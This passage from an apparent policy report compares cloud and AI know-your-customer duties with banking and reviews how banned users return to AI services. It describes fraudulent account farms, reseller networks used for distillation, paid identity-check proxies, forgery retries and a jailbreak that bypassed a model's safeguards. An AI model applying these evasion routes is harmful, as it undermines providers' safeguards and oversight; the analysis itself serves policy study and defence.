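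Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. As of mid-November, the Senate had not passed it.

Similar provisions may become law sooner through the annual defence package, which Congress had not passed by early December. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs that committee, endorsed a group of bills on chip sales to China that members want to include in the package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, also addresses Chinese firms' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

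### How cloud duties compare with banking

| | American banks | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Identify and verify every customer, and the beneficial owners of companies | No general duty in force, as far as the record shows; exporters and data centres must investigate customers under the November 2026 rule |
| Supervisor | FinCEN, together with the agencies that examine banks | BIS for export licences, but nobody who routinely examines how providers identify customers |
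| Penalties | Fines for inadequate checks, even if no sanctioned person got in | Penalties for breaking export or sanctions law, but not for weak identity checks alone |
| Suspicious activity | Banks must report it to the government | No general duty to report; the Cloud Security Act would make reporting voluntary |
| Records | Banks must keep identification records for five years after an account closes | Exporters must keep export records; other customer records depend mainly on the provider's own policy |

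The lack of a supervisor to enforce the rules may matter most. From the early 1970s, banks were legally required to report certain transactions, but regulators did not enforce the requirement and few banks complied. Egan and Heim recount that reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also became more evasive. The experiments with shell companies suggest that banks' checks still have large gaps, so copying the banking rules would not guarantee good checks by cloud providers.

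Requiring cloud providers to report suspicious customers would help detect banned customers who return through another provider, in a way that individual checks cannot. A bank that closes a suspicious account must tell the government, which can connect the report with one from another bank. A cloud provider that drops a suspicious customer may tell nobody, and the customer can apply to a competitor the next day. Banking also has international bodies that support such reporting, including the FATF and the Egmont Group, which links 166 national units that share financial intelligence. Cloud computing has no equivalent, even though using data centres abroad is the main way to get around American chip controls.

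A regulator would have fewer firms to supervise in cloud computing than in banking, because far more companies can offer bank accounts than can supply thousands of advanced chips. That advantage shrinks as smaller firms build data centres to rent out chips.

### Cost and privacy

Opponents of cloud KYC can point to what banks spend on compliance. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. That is nearly 180 times the $229 million in the 2024 federal budget for FinCEN, which suggests how much of the cost of cloud KYC would fall on providers and their customers instead of the government. Egan and Heim reply that their threshold would affect only a small number of customers at a few large, wealthy providers. This is a good answer for their scheme, but not for the 2024 proposal, which set no minimum size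 for the customers it covered.

The strength of the privacy objection depends on what the provider has to find out. Counting chip-hours reveals almost nothing that the provider doesn't already know. Checking what a customer does with the chips could expose trade secrets, and Egan and Heim expect strong resistance from industry to such checks. They would rely on how many chips a customer uses and how the chips are connected, which usually differ between training a model and running one. But a provider cannot tell from this whether a model is for designing medicines or weapons. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

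Directors and owners would also have to hand over their addresses and identity documents. Most have already given them to a bank, as Egan and Heim point out, so the extra effort is small. Each additional copy still adds to the risk of theft, and the defect at Companies House showed that even a government register can expose personal details.

Foreign customers might also move to providers outside American jurisdiction. Heim and colleagues therefore think their scheme would succeed only if other countries adopted it too. BIS's November rule instead applies to data centres in any foreign country if they use the advanced chips BIS controls. A customer that leaves an American provider for a Malaysian one will therefore often face the same restrictions. It could avoid them by renting chips that the United States does not control, if it can find any good enough for the work.

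## What AI developers report about banned users who return

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its outputs, without permission. Anthropic said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its answer. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged about 690 exchanges, an unremarkable number for a programmer who uses Claude every day.

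Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so the three went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Its accounts were on both Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The three AI companies were excluded because of where they are based, so some of this activity came from firms gaining access for the first time, which Anthropic had never banned individually. The reseller, however, was a banned actor that returned repeatedly. The number of accounts is a poor measure of how many such actors there are, since a single reseller can have 20,000 accounts.

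It also doesn't show how fast the reseller had to replace accounts, because Anthropic has not said how long they lasted. If they lasted ten days on average, as in the earlier illustration, the reseller would have needed 730,000 new accounts a year. With a limit of three verified accounts per person, it would have had to recruit about 243,000 people. If the accounts lasted a year, it would have needed fewer than 7,000 people.

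### Tracing accounts to a company

Anthropic first had to recognise which accounts belonged together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. To identify who ran each group, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

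The switch to a new model is weak evidence, since any heavy user might want the latest version. A match with named employees is much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check it the way they could check the link between Garantex and Grinex in company records and on the blockchain.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Erik Cambria, a professor of artificial intelligence in Singapore, said the line between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry because distillation is standard practice in the industry. Austin Horng-En Wang of the research organisation RAND suggested that one reason to publish then was to build a case against letting Chinese companies buy more chips. Anthropic made that case openly in the same report, arguing that distillation on this scale requires advanced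 chips. It also claimed that the Chinese labs' progress depends in significant part on American models, which counts of accounts and exchanges can't establish, even if they are correct.

Other American developers made similar accusations that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was using third-party services to hide where its requests came from. Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, which TechInformed describes as a way to copy the model's abilities. All three companies have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but each was reporting on its own customers.

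A company that distills a rival's model faces little legal risk. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, so a developer probably has no copyright in its model's answers and has to rely on its terms of service. The expected punishment, *F*, in the earlier calculation of when returning is worthwhile would therefore be close to zero for a company in China.

### Actors who came back

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish threat reports about operations they have found on their services. Some describe actors who had lost access before. The clearest case is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

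In May 2026 one of Anthropic's automated filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the platform's location. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users also continued to reach Claude through partners with "zero data retention", meaning that nobody keeps their prompts for later review.

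The ban kept the operator out for only days, but the filter kept working because it screens requests regardless of who makes them. The operator rebuilt the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. The filter didn't block everything, since Claude still helped edit some of the chikungunya research after the operator returned.

The table lists this case with others in which a developer described a return or a possible one.

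| Actor | Earlier action | Basis for the link | Time until return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the platform for life scientists | Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026 | Continued work on the same platform | Days |
| Alibaba | Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in 2026 | Traffic moved to a second pool | "Quickly" |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | Anthropic exposed their campaigns in February 2026 | Anthropic attributed new activity to both | Six months at most |
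| Reseller with more than a dozen customers | Anthropic had banned an "account farm" | Logins through the same intermediary servers | Not stated |
| "Stop News", a Russian influence operation | OpenAI exposed it in October 2024 | The same fake news outlets | A year at most |
| "A2Z", an influence operation | OpenAI disrupted it in 2024 | OpenAI recognised it in a report by Anthropic | At another developer by 2025 |
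| Job fraud with possible North Korean links | OpenAI disrupted similar actors by February 2025 | Similar methods only | Four months at most, if they were the same people |
| "Spamouflage", a Chinese influence operation | OpenAI exposed it in May 2024 | A website that a later user described | About 17 months, if they were the same people |

Only the first row gives a measured delay. Most of the others give the time between two reports, and the actor could have returned on any day in between. Alibaba could move quickly because it already had a second pool of accounts, much as some bus companies registered their successors before regulators shut down the original companies.

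OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers Stop News and A2Z. Stop News was easy to recognise when it returned because it again wrote for websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets. But it generated far fewer images with ChatGPT and used other companies' tools to make videos. It gained little by returning, since its main account on X had only 172 followers in August 2025.

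A2Z may have been using both companies' models all along, rather than moving to Anthropic because of OpenAI's ban. OpenAI connected the two cases only because Anthropic had published enough detail about its own, which is a reason for companies to share such information.

The last two rows are weaker evidence that a banned user returned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) compared the methods of people applying for jobs fraudulently with those of actors OpenAI had disrupted before, but similar methods don't prove that they were the same people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides the Spamouflage link. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement described a website that published dissidents' personal details, and OpenAI recognised the site as one it had exposed in 2024. This suggests that the user belonged to the same large organisation,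 which may have hundreds of staff, but was not necessarily the same person.

OpenAI sometimes declines to connect an operation to one it banned earlier. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI reported finding images that an earlier banned operation had also used, but judged that this was not enough to establish a link.

Some developers describe returns as routine but give no counts. OpenAI says scammers, especially large scam centres, very often respond to a ban by trying to start again with slightly different behaviour. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who automate account creation and switch from one account to the next, partly to keep using free trials.

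### Larger campaigns later in 2026

By September Anthropic had found further distillation campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic had already named DeepSeek and Moonshot in February, so public exposure had evidently not stopped them.

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. That is about nine times the total for all three labs in the February report. These totals don't show how quickly distillation was growing, because some of the increase could reflect better detection and the February report did not say how long its campaigns had lasted.

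Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded questions from its own customers to Claude, presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model, and kept some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

That is fewer than six requests a day per account, while Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 a day at the peak. Low limits on new accounts would have held back Alibaba but not Moonshot, which spread its traffic so thinly that its accounts might never have reached them. For an actor like Moonshot, a provider also has to limit how many accounts one person or company can open.

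Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so banning a reseller's account can affect several actors at once, and an account may not correspond to one person. Labs also bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from resellers. A lab that does this needs no account, so no check at sign-up would reveal it.

Some resellers use login credentials stolen from legitimate customers. Any identity check on such an account would show the legitimate customer who opened it. In a separate case, a criminal used one company's stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack other companies.

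### What developers choose to publish

Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, and describes these too as only a subset of its bans. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025. Dividing the handful of known returns by 40 would not give a return rate, because OpenAI chose which networks to write about and would not know about every return.

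The selection of cases in threat reports could make returning after a ban look more or less common than it is. The reports tend to cover persistent, organised actors, who are probably more likely to return than an ordinary user who loses an account. But ordinary users who open a second account aren't notable enough to be included, and there may be a great many of them.

Developers could publish the share of accounts banned each month that they linked to a new account within 90 days. This would miss returns nobody noticed, but it would give a minimum rate of return and show whether new checks had any effect. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* already publishes similar figures for appeals. It counts 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for July to December 2025, a success rate of about 3.3%, down from about 4% a year earlier.

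The companies also benefit from some of what they report. OpenAI's June 2026 report described Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres, along with a related network that attacked OpenAI itself. OpenAI presented this as a matter of national importance, although it found that most of the posts got little or no attention.

Anthropic's admission that a banned operator was back within days is fairly credible, because a company has less reason to invent a failure than a success. The admission isn't entirely against the company's interest, though, because Anthropic goes on to argue that access to advanced biological capabilities should depend on checking users' institutions and keeping records of what they ask.

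OpenAI acknowledges that its main evidence about banned users' scams is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and that it could not verify their claims about victims and earnings.

### Buying access from a reseller

Researchers outside the AI companies have studied resellers by buying their services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany and the University of Waterloo in Canada, examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests to well-known models. It identified 17 of them and tested three in depth. The researchers compared the quality and safety of the services' answers with those of the official models, and looked for patterns that identify a model. Some services appeared to supply a different model from the one they advertised.

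A service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a test of medical questions, while the official version scored nearly 84%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. A reseller can also swap models for only some requests, which is harder to notice. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes a method for estimating the share of swapped requests from the text of the answers alone.

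The 17 services appeared in 187 academic papers, so many of their users were evidently researchers. The CISPA study attributes demand to high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions. People who have done nothing wrong therefore help pay for the networks that banned actors use, and their ordinary requests help hide those of the banned actors. A developer that blocks a whole country keeps out some dangerous users, but it also gives resellers many honest customers.

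Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found resold access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports discounts of 70% to 90% and describes one reseller with nearly 900 active users. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against stolen logins, but Qian independently found similar prices.

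Resellers can charge so little partly because they pay for some accounts with stolen cards or free trial credit and substitute cheaper models. They also record their customers' prompts and the models' answers. Several Chinese developers told Qian that selling these records was the real business and that cheap access was a way to attract customers.

At these prices, a banned actor can return for less than an honest customer pays. Someone who used to spend $200 a month could get nominally the same service for $20 to $60, with nothing extra to pay for a new identity. But the model may be weaker, the reseller may keep or sell the prompts, and the service may disappear, as four of the 17 had by the time the CISPA researchers finished their paper. A student might accept these risks, but a criminal, or a company with secrets to protect, has more to lose from a stranger reading every request.

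Qian concludes that each new control has created a market for evading it without reducing unauthorised access overall. For example, resellers responded to newer document and selfie checks by recruiting people in poorer countries to pass them. This shows the checks can be evaded, but nobody knows how much unauthorised access there is in total, so it is hard to tell whether it has fallen. Recruiting people should at least have raised resellers' costs.

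### Downloading a model instead

A banned user can also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without an account. The largest ones need expensive chips, but many companies rent out the chips or offer the models as a service.

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its overall capability index. Moonshot's Kimi models are among the leading open-weight models, and Anthropic says Moonshot used Claude's answers to train its models. If so, an excluded company's access to Claude has helped produce a substitute for everyone else Anthropic bans.

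The gap between open-weight and closed models is larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as a Claude model released four months earlier, in February. On long simulated attacks, it performed about as well as a Claude model released seven months earlier, in November.

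Users who switch to an open-weight model may also meet fewer refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model's developer cannot ban anyone from using a downloaded copy or add safeguards to it.

How much a ban hinders such a user depends on the task. OpenAI found that most scammers used ChatGPT for simple jobs such as translation, which an open-weight model could do just as well. A ban matters more to someone who needs the best model, because open-weight models take several months to match it. But an actor who can return through a reseller within days has little reason to wait.

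OpenAI has described one case in which a user associated with Chinese law enforcement apparently carried out a campaign without its model's help. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and cartoons online, though hardly anyone had seen them. The user's reports on the wider programme mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on its own computers, but OpenAI did not establish which model, if any, had replaced ChatGPT in this campaign.

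Other Chinese operators kept using American models even though they had to hide their location. OpenAI could not determine why, but the operators may have preferred the models' quality or found ChatGPT convenient.

### The South Korean bank attacks

In late September and early October 2026, a hacker stole customer data from several South Korean financial firms. Shinhan Bank reported that the breach affected 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000 (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). The security company CrowdStrike published its investigation on 7 October as *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

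The attacker found weaknesses and broke into systems mainly with ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that lets an AI model carry out security tests. ARTEX ran mostly on a model from DeepSeek. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with models from Zhipu and xAI, so not every Claude Code session necessarily involved Claude. But the attacker did ask Claude for help finding places to sell the stolen data.

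CrowdStrike traced all the attacks to one internet address. The attacker had left instructions for the AI tools and records of past sessions in publicly accessible folders there and on a second server. Personal details that the user typed into one session suggested that the suspect was a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike could not confirm that this person carried out the attacks.

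Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, argues that an identity register for AI users would have been no better at finding the suspect, who had made little effort to hide. That is probably true of this investigation, but most investigators can't count on a hacker leaving folders open. If Anthropic or xAI had verified the attacker's identity, police could have asked the company for a name. The name would have been useful only if the attacker had signed up with their own identity, which is doubtful for someone in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

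Nobody has reported that the attacker had been banned before, but the case shows how little a ban by an American developer might have achieved. Without Claude, the attacker would have had to find buyers for the data some other way, but could still have used ARTEX and the DeepSeek model for the break-ins.

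## Identity checks at AI developers

Until recently, a banned user could return to ChatGPT or Claude with little more than a new email address and a payment card. In April 2025 OpenAI began checking identity documents for organisations that wanted its more advanced models, and in April 2026 Anthropic began checking the identities of some Claude users. Both use Persona, a company that compares a photographed document with a live picture of the user's face.

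### Who has to show a document

Anthropic checks the identity of only some users. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may see a verification prompt when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity and safety checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) adds two other triggers, unauthorised resale and use from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

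When Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy to cover identity documents from July, its spokesperson Michael Aciman described a much narrower purpose than the company's help page allows. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes him as saying that the change affected only a small subset of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. By 12 November Anthropic had not said how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed.

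OpenAI has separate checks for people and companies. A person shows a physical government ID and, if asked, takes a selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration or tax number, and describes what it does. It may also have to send official documents, which OpenAI can compare with business and tax records. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that some products require one check and some require both.

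OpenAI also limits how often one person can verify. At first, each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's current help page omits the 90-day period and limits each person to verifying one account or organisation. Further attempts may lead to a block.

This difference affects how many recruits a reseller needs. The reseller in the earlier illustration needed 3,650 new accounts a year. If every account required verification, the 90-day rule would let each recruit verify about four a year, so the reseller would need about 900 recruits. Under the current rule, it would need 3,650. The current rule also inconveniences honest people, such as a freelance engineer who sets up accounts for several clients.

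| Whom the developer checks | Trigger | Proof | What passing unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: some users of Claude | Certain capabilities, routine or safety checks, signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, a flagged account | Physical government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | The capability, or continued use |
| Anthropic: business customers | A reasonable request under the contract | Information about the customer's identity and use of Claude | Continued service |
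| OpenAI: people verifying an account or organisation | Certain models, features or programmes | Physical government photo ID, and a selfie if asked | Eligibility for those products |
| OpenAI: companies | Certain products, including advertising | Registration details and, if asked, official documents | Eligibility for those products |
| OpenAI: other users | Doubts about whether they are eligible | Government ID | Continued use |
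| OpenAI: adults whom its software takes for under 18 | The software's prediction | Government ID and a live selfie | Removal of the restrictions for teenagers |

The row on other users comes from OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, which says the company makes no exceptions. The age check appears in Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), a reposted Chinese commentary. OpenAI learns only that the user is an adult from the age check, so it would not help the company recognise somebody it had banned.

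Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make a business customer responsible for all activity under its account and forbid resale without approval. A customer that builds a product on Claude must also keep its own users within Anthropic's rules on supported countries, but the terms do not require the customer to check those users' identity documents. Other customers reach Claude through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's usage policy covers them too, although the cloud company is better placed to know who they are.

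### Approved lists for the most capable models

A ban applies only to those it names, so a banned actor may be able to get past it by using a new name. A developer that uses an approved list turns away anyone not on it, including a newly formed company, whether or not anyone can connect that company to a ban.

Anthropic limits Mythos 5, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to an approved list of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the US government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

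A list of approved organisations is impractical for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and an employee of an approved organisation can still share their login with someone else. For advanced biology, Anthropic has argued for checking each user's institution. This could admit more people than a short list of partners while excluding individuals who have no laboratory affiliation.

### What a document and a selfie establish

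| Step | What a pass shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The user photographs a document | It looks like one that a government issues | Whether the government did issue it, unless somebody asks the government |
| Software compares the user's face with the photo | The person at the camera resembles the document's holder | Whether that person wants the account or is doing somebody a favour |
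| The user turns their head or blinks | A live person is probably present | Who will use the account afterwards |
| The developer compares the details with its rules and records | The holder is old enough, and the developer has not banned anyone it knows by those details | Who employs the holder, and who owns that employer |

Tarn Software, the company that took over from the banned Marlow Data, could pass every step of the identity check without faking anything, because its new director has a genuine passport and a face that matches the photo. The five people from Marlow could start using the director's login the next morning, and the check would not have revealed them.

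A developer can repeat the identity check later. EconoTimes reported that one Claude user said they passed a check on 31 October and lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Repeated checks make a borrowed identity less convenient, because the person who lent it has to be available each time. They do little if the lender is a company director who works in the same office as the people using the account.

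A passport is also poor evidence of where somebody lives. It shows citizenship, while Anthropic's country rule concerns a person's location and who owns their company. A driving licence is often better evidence of residence.

### Forgeries and honest mistakes

An identity check can fail by accepting a forgery or by refusing an honest person. Neither Anthropic's help page nor OpenAI's gives a rate for either error. If forgers are rare, even an accurate check can refuse more honest people than forgers. Suppose a million people apply, 1,000 of them with forged documents, and the check catches 95% of forgeries but wrongly refuses 1% of honest applicants. It will refuse 950 forgers and 9,990 honest people, so about 91% of the people it refuses will be honest.

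Anthropic lets people attempt the check several times, and says better lighting or a different ID fixes most failures. Retries help honest people whose first photo was blurred, but they also help forgers. If a forgery has a 5% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, a forger who tries five times has about a 23% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95⁵).

Someone who once had to pay a forger for each passport can now use generative AI to produce many images of documents and faces at almost no cost. Limiting the number of attempts to pass a check therefore matters as much as making each check more accurate. Error rates measured in a laboratory will also go out of date as forgeries improve.

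Both developers require the original document and refuse photocopies, screenshots, scans and digital IDs. This prevents the simplest use of a generated image, uploading it as a file. A more capable attacker can show the camera a convincing fake or try to replace the camera's picture with a generated one, so the software also has to check whether the picture shows a real object and a live face.

### Hiring someone to pass

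A banned user can pass an identity check without forgery by paying someone else to complete it with a genuine passport. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) describes a trade in these checks that developed in Russia after Anthropic began checking many Russian users in October. Intermediaries charge 4,000 to 5,000 rubles ($50 to $63 at 80 rubles to the dollar). They recruit citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, often on building sites, and pay them a small share of the fee.

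Life.ru, a state-funded tabloid, took the story from a Telegram channel. It doesn't report how many people have bought the service or how many of their accounts survived, though it warns that buyers may still lose access. But the story is plausible, because it matches what Qian had already found among resellers.

If the price of $50 to $63 is accurate, verification has made returning more expensive, but still worthwhile for a regular user. An account worth $200 a month to its user would cover that price in eight to ten days. The arrangement also leaves traces that a developer could look for, such as a Tajik passport on an account with a Russian user's payment history and habits. Many of the buyers are probably ordinary Russians whom Anthropic excludes because of where they live, and their money helps support a service that banned actors can also use.

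### Checking who owns a company

Anthropic's September 2025 rule against companies controlled from unsupported countries, such as China, requires a different kind of check. Anthropic argued that these countries' laws can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. It also worried that these companies would use Claude to develop competing models through distillation. Free Malaysia Today reported that an Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

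A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese firm and a German one does not meet the rule's majority test, but Anthropic could still exclude it if the Chinese firm controlled it. OFAC's 50 percent rule, by contrast, covers companies that are exactly half owned by sanctioned parties.

The majority test includes indirect stakes, but Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how to count them. Suppose a firm in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software company in Ireland. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shanghai firm 36% of the Irish company, which is not a majority. If Anthropic instead takes one company at a time, as OFAC does, the rule applies, because the Shanghai firm owns a majority of the holding company, which owns a majority of the Irish company. The second method fits the rule's purpose better, because the Shanghai firm can control what the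 Irish company does.

The announcement also gives no method for checking ownership. Anthropic could ask the customer for a chart of its owners, check each link against a company register, and find out where the top company has its headquarters. It would have to repeat this when the owners changed. Anthropic's commercial terms already require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of Claude, though the terms don't mention owners specifically. OpenAI's business check collects registration papers and proof that the applicant may act for the company, but its help page doesn't mention owners either.

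Company registers would confirm only part of the ownership chart, because British companies name their own controllers and American companies no longer have to report theirs to the federal government. A nominee could therefore be listed at the top in place of the real owner. Anthropic could also check who pays the bill and where the users log in. If a supposedly independent Irish company pays from its former parent's account and most of its users are in Shanghai, Anthropic has reason to ask more questions.

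This is affordable for a customer that spends millions of dollars, but not for one with a few cheap subscriptions. A banned group could therefore buy ordinary subscriptions for its members instead of opening a company account.

### The June 2026 export-control order

In June 2026 the US government imposed a rule on Anthropic that depended on each user's nationality. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was available to the public.

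Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including its own employees.

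Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. By then it had been checking documents for about two months, but only for some users.

Even an ID document from every user would not have shown which users the order counted as foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order's definition excluded citizens and lawful residents of the United States. A French passport doesn't show whether its holder is a lawful US resident, and an ordinary American driving licence, which Anthropic accepts as ID, doesn't prove that its holder is a citizen or a lawful permanent resident.

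Employees of business customers would have been even harder to sort by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that foreign employees might use a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or automated agents. If a firm with 200 employees connects its software to Claude through one account, Anthropic may not know which employees are using it. The firm would have to identify its foreign nationals and keep them from using every tool that relied on the model.

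Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify software weaknesses. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that many weaker models, including its competitors', could identify the same weaknesses.

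The department restored access in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. This in effect replaced a test of each user's nationality with a list of trusted organisations, which Anthropic could apply. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the department also lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Customers could use it again the next day.

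Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* likewise attributes the department's decision to security commitments. Anthropic did not have to find a way to verify nationality, and none of the commitments in its announcement was an identity check. The order did not prompt Anthropic's new privacy policy either, since Huxiu reports that the company had already emailed users about the policy on 10 June.

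It remains unclear whether the order was lawful. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked the department to identify its legal authority (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), and a private company sued on 23 June. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The Harvard essay expresses doubt that answering a prompt releases anything, because the user sees only the answer, not the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

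The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If that argument is right, the department had no power under these rules to make Anthropic exclude foreign users within the United States. A similar order in the future would then need a different legal basis to force developers to check the nationality of people there.

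### Russian passport holders

In October 2026 many Russians reported losing access to Claude. The first complaints came at the start of the month from users in Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) mentions one user who had paid $200 a month for more than a year.

Later complaints also came from Russians abroad. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He said Anthropic charged him for his subscription and, two days later, closed his account immediately after he uploaded his passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. One published a letter that cited "a large number of signals" associated with his account but not the rule he had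 broken.

Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them. Its policy on supported countries does not mention citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the closures.

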